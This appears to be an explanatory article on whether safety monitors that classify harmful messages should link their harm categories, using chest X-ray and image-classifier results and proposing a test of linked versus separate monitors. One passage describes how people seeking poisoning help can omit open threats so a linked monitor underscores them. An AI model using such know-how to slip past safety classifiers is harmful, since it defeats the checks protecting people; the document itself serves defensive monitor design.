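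### What links add to a chest X-ray model

Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *TRCGL-Net*, tested links on a problem in which some categories are very rare. Their model looks for 30 findings in chest X-rays, six of which have fewer than 500 training images. They added three components one at a time:

| Version | Mean average precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| basic model | 0.367 | 0.323 |
| plus synthetic images of rare findings | 0.436 | 0.419 |
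| plus attention to relevant parts of the image | 0.438 | 0.405 |
| plus links between findings | 0.441 | 0.437 |

The synthetic images accounted for 94% of the total gain in average precision, and the links for 4%. The links' contribution also depended on their strength. Average precision was 0.428 at half the chosen strength and 0.421 at double the chosen strength, both lower than the 0.438 the model reached without links.

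Macro-F1 is clearer evidence for the links, since it was higher with them at all three strengths. But F1 depends on the threshold as well as on how well the model ranks the images. If links raise the scores of rare findings on all images, F1 can improve even though the model is no better at telling which images contain them. An operator could get the same improvement by lowering the thresholds.

Average precision on the six rare findings was 0.490 with the complete model and 0.128 with a plain one. Shao and colleagues don't report this figure for the version without links. If all the gain from linking had gone to those six findings and the other 24 had not changed, the average for the six would have risen by only about 0.014. Nearly all of the improvement on rare findings must then have come from the other components, mainly the additional examples.

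### How a link can hide a rare harm

In the earlier example, the linked monitor gave the rare harm a probability of 0.80 when the common harm was present. If the monitor wrongly decides that the common harm is absent, it gives the rare harm a probability of only 0.02 for the same message. With a threshold of 1/6, that one error makes it miss the rare harm, despite strong evidence in the wording. A monitor without the link would have given the rare harm a probability of 0.18 and reported it.

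A mistake about the common harm does less damage if the monitor passes on a probability instead of a decision. An ordinary classifier chain doesn't do this. Suppose the monitor gives the common harm a probability of 0.40 before considering the wording about the rare one. The rare harm then has a starting probability of 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.0001, or about 0.008, and the wording raises it to 0.62. A confident mistake still leaves the rare harm with a low probability. If the monitor gives the common harm only 0.01, the same wording raises the rare harm to only 0.06.

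When the common harm really is absent, a score of 0.02 for the rare harm is correct if the frequencies are accurate, because 98% of such messages with the same wording don't contain the rare harm. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is about 0.01, so the monitor still reports the harm. Linking categories therefore doesn't have to make a monitor miss rare harms that occur alone, but the monitor needs accurate frequencies and a threshold that fits the severity of the harm.

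Accurate frequencies are hard to get. Among 10,000 labeled messages, about 500 would contain the common harm, and about ten of those would also contain the rare one. The other 9,500 would contain about one case of the rare harm, with a 39% chance of containing none. The estimated probability would then be zero, and it would stay zero however clearly a message expressed the rare harm. Developers can avoid this by adding a small number to every count, but that number then largely determines the score. The estimates are even worse if annotators recorded only one harm per message, because harms that occur together then appear to exclude each other.

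How often categories occur together can also change after deployment. Suppose that in the training data, requests for help with poisoning nearly always came with an open threat. People who notice that threats trigger the monitor will leave them out. If the probability of a poisoning request without a threat rises from 0.0001 to 0.002, the correct score for the wording in the example is 0.29, but the monitor still gives 0.02. Shao and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medicine, where the findings that occur together may differ between hospitals.

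Image recognition provides the most direct evidence that models miss a category when its usual companion is absent. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary classifier on photographs with several labels each. In one dataset, skis appeared with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. The team tested the 20 categories that depended most on a companion, both with and without it. Mean average precision was 66.2 with the companion and 24.5 without.

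Part of that gap may arise because average precision tends to be lower when there are fewer cases to find. Recall doesn't have this problem. On a clothing dataset, the classifier ranked the correct attribute among its top three for 17.8% of images when the companion was present and for 4.9% when it was absent.

The classifier had no explicit links between categories. It scored each one separately but from the same internal features, and it had apparently learned in training to use the person as a sign of the skis. Removing the rules or connections between a monitor's categories may therefore not stop it from using one category as evidence for another. A monitor like GLiGuard, which computes all its scores from one shared representation of the text, could have the same weakness.

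Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, varied how strongly object and scene were correlated in the training images of models that outline objects. Models trained on more strongly correlated images had a larger gap between their performance on common and rare combinations of object and scene. *Causal Invariance and Counterfactual Learning Driven Cooperative Game for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) warns that methods based on co-occurrence can mistake a coincidence between a frequent and a rare label for a real connection.

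Singh and colleagues compared several remedies on the photographs:

| Training method | Without companion | With companion |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| drop images that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| tenfold weight on images without the companion | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| split features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

The last method divides the model's internal features into two halves. When a training image shows skis without a person, the model learns only through the first half, while the second is held at its recent average. The first half therefore has to represent the skis, and the second can still use the person as a clue. This recovered 4.3 points on skis without a person and similar cases, and performance elsewhere barely fell, but a gap of 37 points remained.

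### Why separate training is not enough

Rare categories still have too few examples when a model doesn't link them to others. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune? (2026)* describes a model that scores types of terrorist attack separately. To compensate for rarity, its training gave each hijacking, the rarest type, about 136 times the weight of a bombing, the most common. The model still did not classify rare types reliably. Extra weight increases the influence of the few hijackings in the training data, but it adds no new examples.

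Changing the training loss has given conflicting results. Sulake (2026), in *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, tested a loss that requires a wider margin for rare findings and gives them more weight late in training. Models trained with it consistently recognized rare findings better than models trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Shao and colleagues got the opposite result on images from the same collection. Their model with this kind of loss had an average precision of 0.033 on rare findings, compared with 0.128 for the plain model. The two studies used different training setups, so the benefit may depend on details that a developer would have to tune.

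*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification (2025)* points out that separate classifiers can also learn from datasets that cover only one category. A developer who needs more examples of a rare harm can therefore use a collection devoted to it, even if nobody has labeled the other harms in those texts. A model can't learn from such a collection which harms occur together.

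The synthetic X-rays improved average precision about 25 times as much as the links did, so for a rare harm, adding examples is a better first step than linking categories. The added examples should include cases where the harm appears without the category that usually accompanies it, since otherwise they may make the model depend more on that category.

### A test of linked and separate monitors

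Whether a particular monitor should link its categories is a question that its developer can test directly:

1. Train the monitor with and without links, on the same data. Train a third version with the links shuffled between categories, to check whether any gain comes from the links themselves or just from a larger model.
2. Collect test messages in which the rare harm occurs alone and others in which it occurs with its usual companion. Add harmless messages and messages that contain only the companion, and label every category in all of them.
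3. For each version, set the threshold for the rare harm so that the false-alarm rate is the same, for example 0.1% of messages without that harm.
4. Compare recall separately for the rare harm alone and with its companion.

Fixing the false-alarm rate prevents a version of the monitor from looking better just because it assigns higher scores. The comparison must include messages with only the companion category, because a linked monitor is most likely to raise false alarms on them. These messages should count in proportion to their share of real traffic.

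Two hundred cases of each kind would be enough to detect a difference in recall of about ten percentage points. In the running example, finding 200 cases of the rare harm alone would take about two million random messages, so the developer would have to search for such cases or write them.

Suppose the test gives these results, where 9% is the share of rare cases that occur alone in the running example:

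| Monitor | Recall with companion | Recall alone | Overall, 9% alone | Overall, 50% alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linked | 90% | 20% | 84% | 55% |
| separate | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The linked monitor performs much better on data that resemble the training set, but it loses its advantage once more than 29% of the rare cases occur alone. The right choice therefore depends on whether that share could rise above 29% in live traffic. The share might stay stable for harms that people reveal without meaning to, such as signs of a mental health crisis. The operator should expect it to rise if the people causing the harm can choose what to leave out.

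A developer can also combine the two monitors and report the rare harm if either score is high enough. Each score then needs a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same, which reduces recall somewhat on both kinds of message. The developer can use the same test to check whether combining the monitors is worth the lost recall.
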